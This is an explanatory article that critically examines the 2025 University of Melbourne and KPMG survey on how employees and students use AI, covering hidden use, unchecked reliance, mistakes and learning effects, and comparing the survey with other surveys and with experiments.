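# How employees and students use AI: findings of the 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG trust study

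## The study and what its percentages count

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. It reached the general public with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and employees and students took it up quickly, often before their employers and universities had decided what to allow. The University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) reported the results that April in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*.

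Much of the study covers whether the general public trusts AI, what people fear from it and how they want governments to regulate it. Two chapters cover how employees and students use it. Some of the study's most striking figures come from these chapters. For example, 57% of employees who use AI said they had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own. The meaning of such figures depends on who answered, how the question was worded and which answers the authors combined.

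### Who ran the study and who paid

Nicole Gillespie, who holds the Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School, and Steve Lockey, a research fellow there, led the study's design, data collection, analysis and reporting. The university and KPMG Australia supported the study through a research partnership, and both funded it along with KPMG International. An advisory group that included KPMG executives gave feedback at various stages. The authors state that the university team worked independently.

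KPMG also sells advice on governing AI, so it benefits from a finding that employers govern AI badly. The University of Melbourne's press release for the study, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, quotes KPMG International's global head of AI describing the firm's "Trusted AI" approach as a way to make trust "measurable for clients". This commercial interest is a reason to check the headlines against the full spread of responses, which the study includes for its questions on misuse, but not a reason to think that anyone tampered with the answers.

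The survey is the fourth in a series. The first covered only Australia in 2020, the second covered five countries in 2021, and the third covered 17 in 2022. The 2022 round took place just before ChatGPT came out, so it is a useful but imperfect baseline.

### Who answered

The survey company Dynata supplied the respondents from its online panels of people who have agreed to take surveys. Each country contributed between 1,001 and 1,098 adults, in proportions that mostly match official statistics for age, gender and region. Because the national samples are about the same size, the study's worldwide figures are roughly averages over countries, and Estonia counts about as much as India.

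The questions about work went to the 32,352 respondents who had a full-time or part-time job. The study calls them all employees, although 16% work for themselves and another 7% own a business with staff. The questions about education went to 2,499 students, of whom 65% were at university, 16% in vocational or technical programs and 18% in secondary school. All were at least 18. Each country had few students, from 28 in Switzerland to 115 in Nigeria, so the authors did not compare students across countries.

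To exclude careless answers, the team removed people who rushed through the questionnaire or failed its attention checks, which appeared at two points. The team also removed people who failed only one check if they showed other signs of not reading, such as repeatedly ticking the same answer or typing nonsense into the open questions.

The samples from emerging economies contain too many university graduates. The study follows the International Monetary Fund in classing 17 of its countries as emerging, among them India, China, Brazil and Poland, and the other 30 as advanced. In the Indian sample 87% had a degree, compared with 31% in the German sample. Gillespie and colleagues say that the samples from most advanced economies came close to the real population in this respect. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more likely to live in urban areas than the general population of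 those countries. When the team reran its comparisons between the two groups of countries with age and education held constant, the differences remained, which supports the claim that AI use is more common in emerging economies. However, this does not correct the percentages for individual countries, so the study's figures for Indian employees are closer to figures for Indian employees with degrees and an internet connection.

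### How many people use AI, and how often

The survey asked employees how often they intentionally use AI tools in their work, and asked students the same question about their studies. The word "intentionally" is meant to exclude AI that runs in the background, such as in email filters and search engines.

| How often | All employees | Employees, advanced economies | Employees, emerging economies | Students |
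|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 27% | 35% | 15% | 8% |
| A few times a year | 15% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Every few months | 15% | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Monthly | 12% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Weekly | 14% | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| Daily | 17% | 12% | 24% | 26% |
| **Regular use (every few months or more)** | 58% | 49% | 72% | 83% |
| **Weekly or daily** | 31% | 24% | 42% | 51% |

The study's headline finding is that 58% of employees and 83% of students use AI regularly. This is a generous definition of "regular", since it includes anyone who uses AI at least every few months. Only 31% of employees use it weekly or daily. The cut-off is also ambiguous, because someone who uses ChatGPT three or four times a year could fairly answer either "a few times a year" or "every few months", and only the second answer counts as regular use. Among employees, 15% chose each answer. The weekly figure avoids this ambiguity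 and is a better measure of how far AI has become part of ordinary work.

Use varies widely by country and industry. At least 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reported regular use, compared with less than half in most advanced economies. In information technology, finance and the media, between 72% and 85% of employees reported regular use, compared with between 43% and 47% in government, health care and transport. Among employees who never use AI, 58% said that the tools do not help with their work or that their job does not call for them, while only 12% said they did not trust the tools.

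The study measures growth over time in the 17 countries that were also surveyed in 2022, where the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. These figures include even rare use, so they are not comparable with the 58% (the matching figure for all 47 countries is 73%). The two surveys questioned different people, and the wording on employee use changed somewhat between them. The 54% also dates from before ChatGPT, so those employees were mostly not referring to the kind of tool that people now mean by AI at work. Use has surely grown, but the exact amount is less certain.

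Gallup has found lower use of AI at work in the United States than the Melbourne study did. *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running tracker of AI in the workplace, reports that 53% of US employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, with 32% using it a few times a week or more and 16% daily. The closest figure in the Melbourne study is 66% of US employees, from a survey more than a year and a half older. Because use has grown since then, the two sources disagree by more than those 13 points. In *AI Use at Work Rises*, a Gallup article, Kemp put the US figure at only 40% in the second quarter of 2025 and 45% in the third.

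The gap may come partly from question wording and partly from Gallup leaving out the self-employed. Gallup also recruits its panel by random sampling. Gillespie and colleagues do not claim this for Dynata's panel, and people who answer online surveys for a panel company may well be keener on new software than their colleagues. The study's figures for AI use are probably too high, at least for the United States.

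73% of employees who use AI named general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude among the main ones they use for work. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa came next at 45%, so "using AI at work" includes using some fairly simple tools. Among students, the figures were 89% for generative tools and 42% for voice assistants.

Among employees who use AI, 70% use free, publicly available tools, 42% use tools from their employer and 18% pay for a public tool. Among students, 89% use free tools, 26% use tools from their school or university and 12% use paid ones. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the employee figures add up to 130%, so the 70% evidently includes many people who also use a tool from their employer.

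### How to read the figures on misuse

Each misuse question was about how often employees had done something at work, such as uploading company information to a public AI tool. The possible answers were "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "very often". The headline percentages usually count every answer above "never", so an employee who did it once and answered "rarely" counts as much as one who does it every day. The questions also set no time limit, so that one occasion may have been a year or two ago.

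Gillespie and colleagues report that 56% of employees who use AI have made mistakes in their work because of it. That figure combines the 25% who answered "rarely" with the 31% who answered "sometimes" or more often; the other 44% answered "never". The university's press release says that many employees "are making mistakes in their work due to AI (56 per cent)". The present tense suggests a habit, but almost half of the 56% answered "rarely".

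The press release also drops the base, meaning the group that the percentage is a percentage of. These questions concern employees who use AI. The 27% who never use it at work have no AI mistakes to report, and a manager who wants to know about the whole staff has to count them too. A rough conversion:

- 73% of all employees use AI at work at least occasionally.
- 56% of that 73% is about 41% of all employees who have ever made a mistake due to AI.
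- 31% of that 73% is about 23% of all employees who have done so "sometimes" or more often.

The 41% and 23% are the writer's own calculations, not results from the study, and they assume that everyone who uses AI at work answered the question. The same survey question can therefore give 56%, 41%, 31% or 23%, depending on what is counted. Multiplying the other figures on employee misuse by 0.73 also converts them to shares of all employees. The equivalent adjustment for students makes little difference, because 92% of them use AI in their studies. If the study overstates how many employees use AI, as the Gallup figures suggest for the United States, the shares of all employees would be even lower.

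The study also uses different cut-offs in different chapters. In the chapter on work, 43% of employees who use AI say they have felt unable to complete their work without it, but in the chapter on students the figure for employees is 66%. Of these employees, 34% answered "never", 23% "rarely" and 43% "sometimes" or more. The figures differ because only the chapter on students counts those who answered "rarely".

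The cut-off matters most when comparing the two groups. Among students who use AI, 53% have felt this way at least sometimes and 77% at least rarely. With the same cut-off for both groups, the student figure is 10 or 11 points higher than the employee figure. Comparing the 43% for employees with the 77% for students gives a gap of 34 points, mostly because only the student figure includes people who answered "rarely".

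The study sets a much higher bar for good conduct. It reports that only about half of employees regularly engage critically with AI, such as by verifying output and considering a tool's limits. This figure counts only employees who do so "most of the time" or "always", so checking output "sometimes" is not enough. Yet an employee who fails to evaluate output even "rarely" counts toward the headline figure for careless reliance. Each threshold is defensible, since people should check their work routinely and a single leak of customer data can do harm, but together they make employees' conduct look worse than one consistent cut-off would.

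### What self-reports can and cannot show

Gillespie and colleagues also warn that their results may understate how common misuse is, even though they kept the survey anonymous to encourage honesty. Survey respondents tend to under-report conduct that others would disapprove of, which is known as social desirability bias.

One pair of answers fits that warning. While 47% of employees who use AI said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, 63% said they had seen or heard of other people doing so. The second number would be larger even if everybody told the truth, because a whole office can see one careless colleague, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure the size of the bias. The bias is probably real, but nobody can tell from this survey how big it is. It affects how many people admit to something, so it doesn't cancel the low cut-off, which affects how much they had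 to do before the study counted them.

The study's findings come from people's own reports, which the researchers did not compare with records of AI use or with finished work. Each person answered the survey only once, in late 2024 or early 2025, and AI tools and people's habits in using them have changed since.

A single round of questions cannot establish causes either. Gillespie and colleagues write in their notes on method that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", but their discussion sometimes suggests causes. They say that pressure to keep up may contribute to what they call complacent use, meaning careless reliance on AI, and cite as support that employees who feel more strain at work also report more complacent use. The correlation is 0.31, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one. It could arise because strain makes people careless, because careless work produces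 strain, or because a heavy workload produces both.

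## Hidden use and AI work presented as one's own

In the study, "non-transparent use" means avoiding telling others that one has used AI, or presenting AI-generated content as one's own. Gillespie and colleagues asked about each separately. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An accountant who has ChatGPT check a spreadsheet and tells no one has hidden her use of AI without presenting AI-generated content as her own. A manager may sign a generated memo as his own work even though his whole office knows that he drafts everything with Copilot.

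Using a banned tool is different from hiding AI use. One employee may hide the use of an approved tool, perhaps out of embarrassment, without breaking any rule, while another may openly paste text into a banned chatbot.

### Where the line falls

Respondents had to decide for themselves what they ought to have revealed. Suppose an employee writes a letter, runs it through a grammar checker and does not mention doing so. This is AI use, because the study's list of generative tools includes Grammarly. But few recipients expect to be told about a grammar check, and the letter is still the employee's. The question asked how often people had "avoided revealing" their use, which suggests a decision to keep quiet, so most people would probably not count a grammar check, though some would.

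An employee who has a chatbot write an entire report and submits it under their own name without saying so has both hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Many real cases are less clear, such as a report that a person outlined, a chatbot drafted and the person then rewrote. Two honest people could disagree about whether that person presented AI work as their own.

A student's essay is supposed to show what the student can do, so handing in a generated one defeats its purpose. Authorship matters less in offices. Executives have long signed letters that their assistants wrote, and an employer may not mind who or what drafted a report as long as it is correct. When employees present AI content as their own, it can therefore range from deceit to ordinary office practice.

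### What employees and students reported

The percentages below are shares of those who use AI for work or study. "Ever" counts every answer except "never".

| | Employees, ever | Employees, at least sometimes | Students, ever | Students, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing AI use | 61% | 42% | 75% | 56% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | 39% | 64% | 45% |

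Gillespie and Lockey also report the 61% and 55% figures in their article for The Conversation, *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*.

The better-known figure, 57%, is harder to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues write that 57% of employees have used AI in non-transparent ways, including presenting its content as their own "or" avoiding revealing their use. Read literally, that is the share who have done at least one of the two. But 61% have avoided revealing their use, so that share must be at least 61%. The 57% also cannot be the share who have done both, because only 55% have presented AI content as their own. Based on the two items alone, between 61% and 100% have done at least one, and between 16% and 55% have done both.

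Gillespie and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 57%, but it is probably an average. The mean of 61% and 55% is 58%, and rounding could explain the one-point difference. In their chart of employee misuse, the "overall" figure for "never" is 44%, which is also the average of the "never" figures for the chart's eleven questions. If the 57% is an average, it is not the share of employees who did any particular thing, so "57% of employees hide their AI use" has no exact meaning. The better figures are 61% for hidden use and 55% for passing off AI work as one's own.

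The share of employees who had presented AI content as their own also varied widely between countries. It was 43% in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) and 87% in their *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025). For the United States, their *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence US summary report* (2025) gives 50%, but KPMG's US press release (2025) gives 53%. The differences between countries may reflect attitudes to authorship as much as honesty, and the survey cannot separate the two.

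Students are more likely than employees to report hiding their AI use, by 14 percentage points, and presenting AI content as their own, by 9 points. This may be partly because students use AI more often and so have more occasions to hide it. They may also have more reason to hide it, since a generated essay can count as cheating, unlike a generated email.

Students may also under-report inappropriate AI use more than employees do. Among students who use AI, 56% said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, but 84% had seen or heard of other students doing so. That gap is 28 points, compared with 16 among employees, though it may be wider because students talk more freely among themselves.

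### How the 57% changed as others repeated it

The study itself is inconsistent in its wording. In the chapter on work, Gillespie and colleagues write of employees avoiding revealing their AI use "or" presenting AI-generated content as their own. In the executive summary, they write that over half of employees avoid revealing their use "and present AI-generated content as their own". The University of Melbourne's press release used "and" with the 57% figure, and KPMG's South African firm repeated that sentence in its own version of the release on 9 May 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* also uses "and", but gives "over half" instead of the number.

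Joining the two behaviors with "and" means accusing the same employee of having AI do the writing and then covering it up. At most 55% of employees who use AI can have done both, even once, and the true share may be much lower.

Business Insider, a news site, kept the "and" but specified whom workers hide their AI use from. Its headline, reproduced in Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*, was that over half of workers hide it "from their bosses". The survey question did not mention bosses. An employee who told her manager about all her AI use but kept it from a client could truthfully answer that she had avoided revealing it.

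In the trade press, HR Grapevine (2025) described the respondents as "over 48,000 workers", but that is the whole sample, and the misuse figures come from only the roughly 23,600 employees who use AI. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* stayed closer to the study's wording by keeping "or", and reported 51% for Australia and 57% worldwide.

By 2026 the claim had grown further. In *The AI Your Organization Doesn't Know It's Using*, Levin wrote that 57% of employees report "actively hiding" their use, and inferred that in most organizations the majority of AI-assisted output flows through "invisible channels". The survey does not support that inference, because it counted people and did not measure their output.

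### The Harvard Business Review argument

Levin took the figure from *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage*, an article by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers published in *Harvard Business Review* on 10 June 2026. An OODA Loop news brief with the same title reproduces the article's opening, which describes a 31-year-old physician who uses AI several times a day. He had built a reusable prompt template for DoximityGPT, an AI tool that complies with US medical privacy rules and that his organization had approved. He said that the template "produces astoundingly good results". He had not shared it with his colleagues, although they had told him they were struggling with the same tool and he believed the template would help them.

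Anicich and Brouwers then cite the Melbourne study of "more than 48,000 respondents" for the claim that 57% of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI at work. They leave out the part about presenting AI content as one's own and, like HR Grapevine, give the wrong total for the percentage. Their main point, which doesn't depend on the number, is that hidden use is one problem, but what people learn in private, such as sequences of prompts and ways of chaining tools together, matters more.

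Researchers have long studied why employees keep silent at work, but they have mostly looked at silence about bad news, ethical concerns and operational risks. In a passage quoted in Currier's (2026) *Why Employees Aren't Transparent About Their AI Usage*, Anicich and Brouwers argue that AI also brings "the suppression of solutions". An employee can now find a way to do a three-hour task in 20 minutes and easily conceal it, so employers lose more from silence than they used to.

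In 2023, before the study, Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, wrote that people were streamlining their jobs with AI but that "the inventors aren't telling their companies about their discoveries", as Fortune (2023) reported. Gillespie and colleagues advise employers to make it safe for staff to talk about how they use AI, partly for oversight and partly so that good methods spread.

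The argument is plausible, but the 57% figure does little to support it. The survey asked whether people had revealed that they used AI, not whether they had shared what they learned. The physician worked with an approved tool that his colleagues also used, so he could have answered "never" to both survey questions while keeping his template to himself. Conversely, an employee who hides that ChatGPT polishes his emails may know nothing that would help anyone else. The physician's story shows that people do withhold useful methods, but measuring how many do so, and how much their employers lose as a result, would require a different survey.

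### Why people keep quiet

Unclear rules are a common explanation for hidden use. In 2024 the workplace messaging company Slack sorted workers into types by their attitude to AI and called one type "underground" users. Fortune (2024) attributed their secrecy to unclear rules and expectations. But their behavior was closer to reticence than to concealment, since 74% did not talk about their use or encourage others to take it up, and the other 26% would share if someone asked.

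Several surveys have found that workers fear being judged for using AI. According to Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers*, a Slack survey of more than 17,000 workers found that 48% would prefer to hide their AI use from their managers, and many were afraid of seeming lazy or less competent. In a 2026 survey of 8,800 business leaders and employees by Employment Hero, an employment software company, 42% of employees felt that using AI at work was like cheating, and 33% used it secretly. *Shadow AI* (Smith, 2026) reports both figures, although its headline gives 42% as the share who use AI in secret.

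Others stay silent because silence pays. Braun (2025) reported a survey by the software company Ivanti in which nearly a third of workers who use AI kept it secret. EMARKETER's *AI at work* lists the reasons that people gave for not disclosing their use:

- 36% liked having a "secret advantage".
- 30% thought their bosses would respond to higher productivity by giving them more work.
- 30% feared that their jobs would be cut or reduced.
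- 29% worried that their skills would seem less valuable.
- 27% did not want people to question their abilities.
- 24% pointed to the poor public image of AI tools.

These percentages add up to 176%, so respondents must have been able to give more than one reason. Fear of being judged is also hard to separate from fear of losing out, because someone whose skills look less valuable may also lose their job.

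The explanations for hidden use call for different remedies. A clear policy helps employees who do not know whether AI is allowed, but not those who expect to be given more work if they finish early. Anseel, the dean of a business school, writes in *Why your colleagues stay silent about their ChatGPT use* that employees want assurance that their employer will not exploit the time they save.

Some people have no particular reason for not mentioning their AI use. In a survey by the software company Slingshot, 45% of employees kept their AI use to themselves. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that those under 29 worried about being judged (47%) or seeming to cut corners (44%), while 57% of those aged 45 to 60 just did not feel the need to mention it. Like the employee with the grammar checker, these older employees can hardly be called secretive.

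### What honesty costs

The fear of being judged has some basis. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and consistently found that people who revealed that they relied on AI seemed less trustworthy. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers call this a paradox because openness normally makes people more trusted. They warn that it could affect anyone who uses AI to write cover letters, grade papers or draft advertisements.

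The workplace software company Atlassian tested whether workers can reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use by explaining why they used it. In the experiment, described in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, nearly 1,000 participants judged workers who differed in what they said about AI. Participants rated workers who said they used it for the team's benefit 11 percentage points higher on effort than those who cited their own efficiency, and were 8 points more likely to recommend them. But workers who did not mention AI did much better than either group.

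The penalty seems to depend on the workplace. Atlassian also found that in companies that celebrate AI use, AI users hardly seemed lazier than other workers, and seemed more efficient than those who disclosed nothing. This is encouraging for employers who want openness, but such companies may differ from others in many other ways.

Experiments like these isolate the effect of one disclosure. In a real office, colleagues have years of other evidence about each other, so a single admission probably matters less. Comparing admitting AI use with never mentioning it also leaves out the risk that an employee who stays silent gets caught. Still, employers who tell staff to always declare AI use are asking them to do something that can harm the employees' own reputations.

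### Surveys that find less hiding

Atlassian's survey seems at first to contradict the Melbourne study, in which 61% of employees who use AI had avoided revealing it. Atlassian found that 94% of US knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) had used AI in the past month, and that nearly 80% were "entirely transparent" about it with managers and peers. Elsewhere, Atlassian puts the share who are open about their use at roughly three in four.

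Other surveys' figures fall between the two. The payroll company Gusto found that 45% of US employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors, according to EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*. Gusto surveyed 1,000 employees, according to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*. In Britain, a third of workers avoid telling senior colleagues that they use AI, according to HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*.

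| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Have ever avoided revealing AI use | 61% |
| Slack, in Ynetnews | Would prefer managers not to know | 48% |
| Gusto, in EMARKETER | Have used AI without telling supervisors | 45% |
| Slingshot, in BetaNews | Do not disclose AI use | 45% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Avoid revealing AI use at least sometimes | 42% |
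| Employment Hero, in Smith | Use AI covertly | 33% |
| UK polling, in HRreview | Avoid telling senior colleagues | About 33% |
| Atlassian | Are not fully open with managers and peers | 20–25% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each survey asked. An employee who kept quiet about using AI once in 2023 and has talked about it freely since counts toward the Melbourne study's 61%, but would probably call herself transparent if Atlassian asked. Counting only those who hide their use at least sometimes lowers the Melbourne figure to 42%, which closes about half the gap. The Slack figure measures preference rather than behavior, and people who would rather their boss didn't know may still tell them.

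The samples also differ. Atlassian surveyed US knowledge workers, nearly all of whom use AI, while the Melbourne study covered every kind of job in 47 countries. People have less reason to hide their AI use when almost everyone uses it. Atlassian's survey also came more than a year later, when using AI at work had become more ordinary.

Gusto's sample probably contained a far larger share of AI users than the US workforce does. Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at work. If 45% of all US employees had used it without their supervisors' knowledge, that would be about 85% of those users.

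Social desirability bias would make the Melbourne figure too low and Atlassian's share of transparent workers too high. Even so, 58% of AI users in the Melbourne study said they rarely or never avoid revealing their use. The results fit a workforce in which most AI users have kept quiet about their use at some point and a smaller but still large group does so repeatedly.

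## Unchecked reliance, mistakes and dependence

An employee can be completely open about using AI and still use it carelessly. The study's term for such careless reliance, "complacent use", is a loose one, and reports of the study often merge four different things:

- using AI output without evaluating it
- putting in less effort because AI is available
- making mistakes because of AI
- being unable to finish work without AI

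Any of these can occur without the others. A translator who corrects every line of a machine draft puts in less effort than before without being careless. An analyst may check a generated summary, miss an error and pass it on. His colleague may pass on a summary without checking it, and it may happen to be correct.

### How common each one is

These are shares of people who use AI for work or study. As before, "ever" includes those who answered "rarely".

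| | Employees, ever | Employees, at least sometimes | Students, ever | Students, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% | 76% | 49% |
| Put in less effort, knowing they could rely on AI | 72% | 51% | 81% | 60% |
| Made mistakes due to AI | 56% | 31% | 65% | 39% |
| Felt unable to complete work without AI | 66% | 43% | 77% | 53% |
| Relied on AI for a task rather than learning to do it | 72% | 49% | 81% | 57% |

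For employees, the figures on effort are the least alarming, since people use tools like these to save effort. Someone who now writes routine letters in ten minutes instead of thirty could truthfully report putting in less effort. The same answer is more worrying from students, because they learn from an assignment largely through the effort they put into it.

Gillespie and colleagues did not ask how serious the mistakes were, so a wrong date that a colleague caught counts as much as a false figure in published accounts. They think the mistakes probably come from incorrect or invented AI content, and perhaps also from people misreading the output, but they did not ask about causes. They also did not ask how many mistakes employees make without AI, so the 56% figure does not show that AI has made work less accurate overall.

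### When it is reasonable not to check

Checking AI output takes time, and how much is worthwhile depends on what happens if the output is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for twenty newsletter names has nothing to verify. A rough translation of an email is usually good enough for deciding whom to forward it to, because someone will soon notice a mistake and can easily fix it. But a wrong drug dose can hurt a patient before anyone notices, and a lawyer cannot easily take back an invented citation once it is in a court filing.

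The study advises employees to "validate output when important for work", but its survey question had no such condition. It asked how often people had relied on AI output without evaluating the information, so an unchecked newsletter counts the same as an unchecked drug dose. The question also did not define "evaluating". Some people who read a draft through and found it sensible will have counted that as evaluating it, and others will not. The 66% therefore includes an unknown number of sensible decisions not to check.

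### Dependence and lost skills

People can feel unable to finish their work without AI for different reasons. A programmer may have forgotten how to write code that he once wrote easily. A shop owner who never knew how to build a website may have gained the ability to build one, but only with AI. Or a manager may have set deadlines that nobody could meet unaided.

Gillespie and colleagues write that their findings "underscore the risk of employee skill degradation over time". The risk is real, but a single survey cannot show a decline, and this one did not test anyone's skills. A more relevant finding is that 49% of employees who use AI said they at least sometimes have it do a task rather than learning to do it themselves. This matters only if the skill was worth learning. Among employees whose organizations use AI, 55% said it had increased the use and development of skills at work, while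 13% said it had reduced them.

Almost half of employees who use AI (48%) at least sometimes turn to it instead of involving other people. This may save everyone time, but it removes a chance for someone else to spot an error.

### Critical engagement

The researchers call the opposite of complacency "critical engagement". They asked employees how often they check that AI output is accurate before using it, consider a tool's limitations, critically evaluate output, reflect on whether they are using AI appropriately, and think about the ethical implications of using AI-generated content. On average, 48% of employees said they do these things most of the time or always, compared with 52% of students who use AI.

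Verifying accuracy was the most common habit, with 56% of employees doing it most of the time or always and only 4% never doing it. Thinking about ethical implications was the least common, at 42%. Someone who has AI shorten an email has little reason to consider the ethics, so the average, which suggests that only half engage critically, makes fact-checking seem rarer than it is.

Some employees who usually verify the accuracy of AI output have also relied on it at some point without evaluating it. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them have done both, because 56% and 66% add up to 122%.

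### What predicts critical engagement

To find out which employees are more likely to engage critically, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers of employees in organizations that use AI. It gives each predictor a standardized coefficient:

| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI at work | -0.24 |
| Performance benefits from AI at work | 0.21 |
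| Responsible AI governance | 0.11 |
| Negative impacts of AI at work | 0.06 |

A standardized coefficient expresses both the predictor and the outcome in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If two employees match on all the other predictors but one scores one standard deviation higher on AI literacy, the model predicts that this employee will score 0.41 standard deviations higher on critical engagement. Researchers can use these coefficients to compare predictors measured on different scales, but an employer cannot use them to work out how many more people would check AI output after a training course.

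The coefficient for trust is negative, so employees who trust AI more engage with it less critically. They also use it slightly more often, with trust having a coefficient of 0.05 in a separate model of frequency of use.

Like the link between strain and complacent use, these numbers show only associations, although the study's description of AI literacy as "a key lever" suggests an effect. Trust may make people check less, or people who check may find errors and lose their trust. Benefits may encourage careful use, or careful users may get more out of AI.

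The literacy result has a further problem, because the researchers measured literacy largely by asking people to rate their own knowledge and ability, including their ability to identify ethical issues with AI. That is close to asking whether they think about the ethics of AI content, which is part of the critical engagement score. Employees with a high opinion of themselves would score well on both, so some of the 0.41 probably reflects this overlap. AI-trained employees do report more regular critical engagement (53%, against 40% of those without training), but they also report more misuse. A better test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a workforce and compare how often each half checks AI output.

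### How the 66% became "they don't fact-check"

As with mistakes, the University of Melbourne used the present tense in its press release, saying that many "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66 per cent)". In its US release, KPMG said that 58% of US workers admit to relying on AI without "properly" evaluating the outcomes. The survey question did not include the word "properly", so an employee who had only skimmed every output could still have answered "never".

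In the survey, 56% of employees who use AI said that they verify its accuracy most of the time or always. Only about 48% of all employees, including those who don't use AI, have ever relied on its output without evaluating it. Both figures contradict the May 2025 Euronews article *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job*, in which Desmarais wrote that most employees use AI regularly but "admit they don't fact-check its results" before using them at work.

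Desmarais also reported that 56% had made mistakes through using AI "without subsequent fact-checking". This merges two of the four behaviors, because the question on mistakes did not mention fact-checking. Employees who reported mistakes were therefore not admitting that they had failed to check. Employees probably overstate how carefully they check, which is a good reason to doubt the 56% who say they usually verify output.

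### Benefits alongside mistakes

Employees in the same survey also reported benefits from AI at work. Among those whose organizations use it, 67% said that AI had increased efficiency (9% said it had reduced it), and 58% said that it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions (10% said it had made them worse). Other results were more mixed. For example, 40% reported a lower workload and 26% a higher one, while 39% said that AI had increased the time they spend on repetitive tasks and 36% said it had reduced it.

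Most employees can report better accuracy even though most AI users report mistakes, because one question covered AI's overall effect and the other covered any mistake at all. If a bookkeeper's AI tool catches ten errors a month and introduces one, her accounts are more accurate, but she has still made a mistake due to AI. The two questions also went to different groups, since people who never use AI themselves could still report its benefits in their workplace.

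Both figures are self-reported, and people can report only the mistakes they notice. An employee who never checks AI output may therefore report fewer mistakes and higher quality than a colleague who checks carefully. This means the survey cannot show whether AI has made work more or less accurate overall.

### What students think AI does to their education

Most students said that AI had made their studies more efficient (69%) and improved the quality or accuracy of their work (56%), and 55% said that it had reduced their workload. They were far more divided about its effects on thinking, fairness and relationships:

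| Effect of AI on | Increased | No impact | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Fair and equitable assessment | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| Communication and collaboration with teachers and peers | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| Trust in students | 30% | 36% | 34% |

Of the students who use AI, three quarters at least sometimes ask it a question instead of asking their teacher or lecturer. This may help a student who is too shy to raise a hand, but the teacher loses a chance to find out what the student has misunderstood.

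The even split on critical thinking could mean that AI helps some students and harms others, or that students cannot tell how it affects them. People have trouble noticing a decline in their own thinking, especially while their essays are getting better. To find out whether students are losing skills, researchers have to test them without AI.

### What experiments show about learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed such tests in the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). Although K-12 means kindergarten through high school, most of the studies of students took place in colleges, so they suit a comparison with the mostly university-level students in the Melbourne survey. The researchers found strong causal evidence in only 52 of 1,686 papers, 42 of them about tools for students. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when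 students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, although neither use helps consistently.

Studies in which AI does the work support the worry about lost skills. Barcaui (2025) found that AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation faster, but they did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In a study by Chen and colleagues (2026), beginning programmers in Canada who had AI generate complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the solution.

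Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied an online math platform in the United States. Some of its practice problems are text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others rely on graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. A general decline in effort or ability would probably have affected both kinds, so this is fairly good evidence that some students were skipping the practice, though the researchers did not see them use AI.

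Results are better when students use AI to learn. Several experiments found immediate gains, and in two US studies they persisted three days to a week later. Other experiments found no benefit over ordinary materials. Even general-purpose chatbots can help. Anand and Idan (2026) found that US college students who used one to study unfamiliar material did better on a test taken without AI. Students who were better at prompting the chatbot and at filtering and verifying its output learned the most, which fits the idea that critical engagement matters. But earlier studies of Turkish high school students and US undergraduates found that those who used general-purpose AI did worse when working without it. Walker and colleagues suggest that how students used AI may explain the difference, but say the evidence does not establish this.

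They also found that students often enjoy AI tools more without learning more. This is a reason for caution about the claim by 50% of students in the Melbourne survey that AI had increased their use and development of skills.

Press coverage of the review varied. Schwartz (2026) stressed in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, published in Education Week, that some uses look more promising than others and that almost all come with caveats. Meltzer (2026) began *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, published on the news site Chalkbeat, by stating flatly that most AI tools don't help students learn, which is harsher than the review's mixed results.

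The economist David Deming (2026) was more hopeful. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, he counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Because researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, he also looked at the 14 studies whose authors had definitely registered their plans in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion. This is reassuring, though 14 studies is a small sample.

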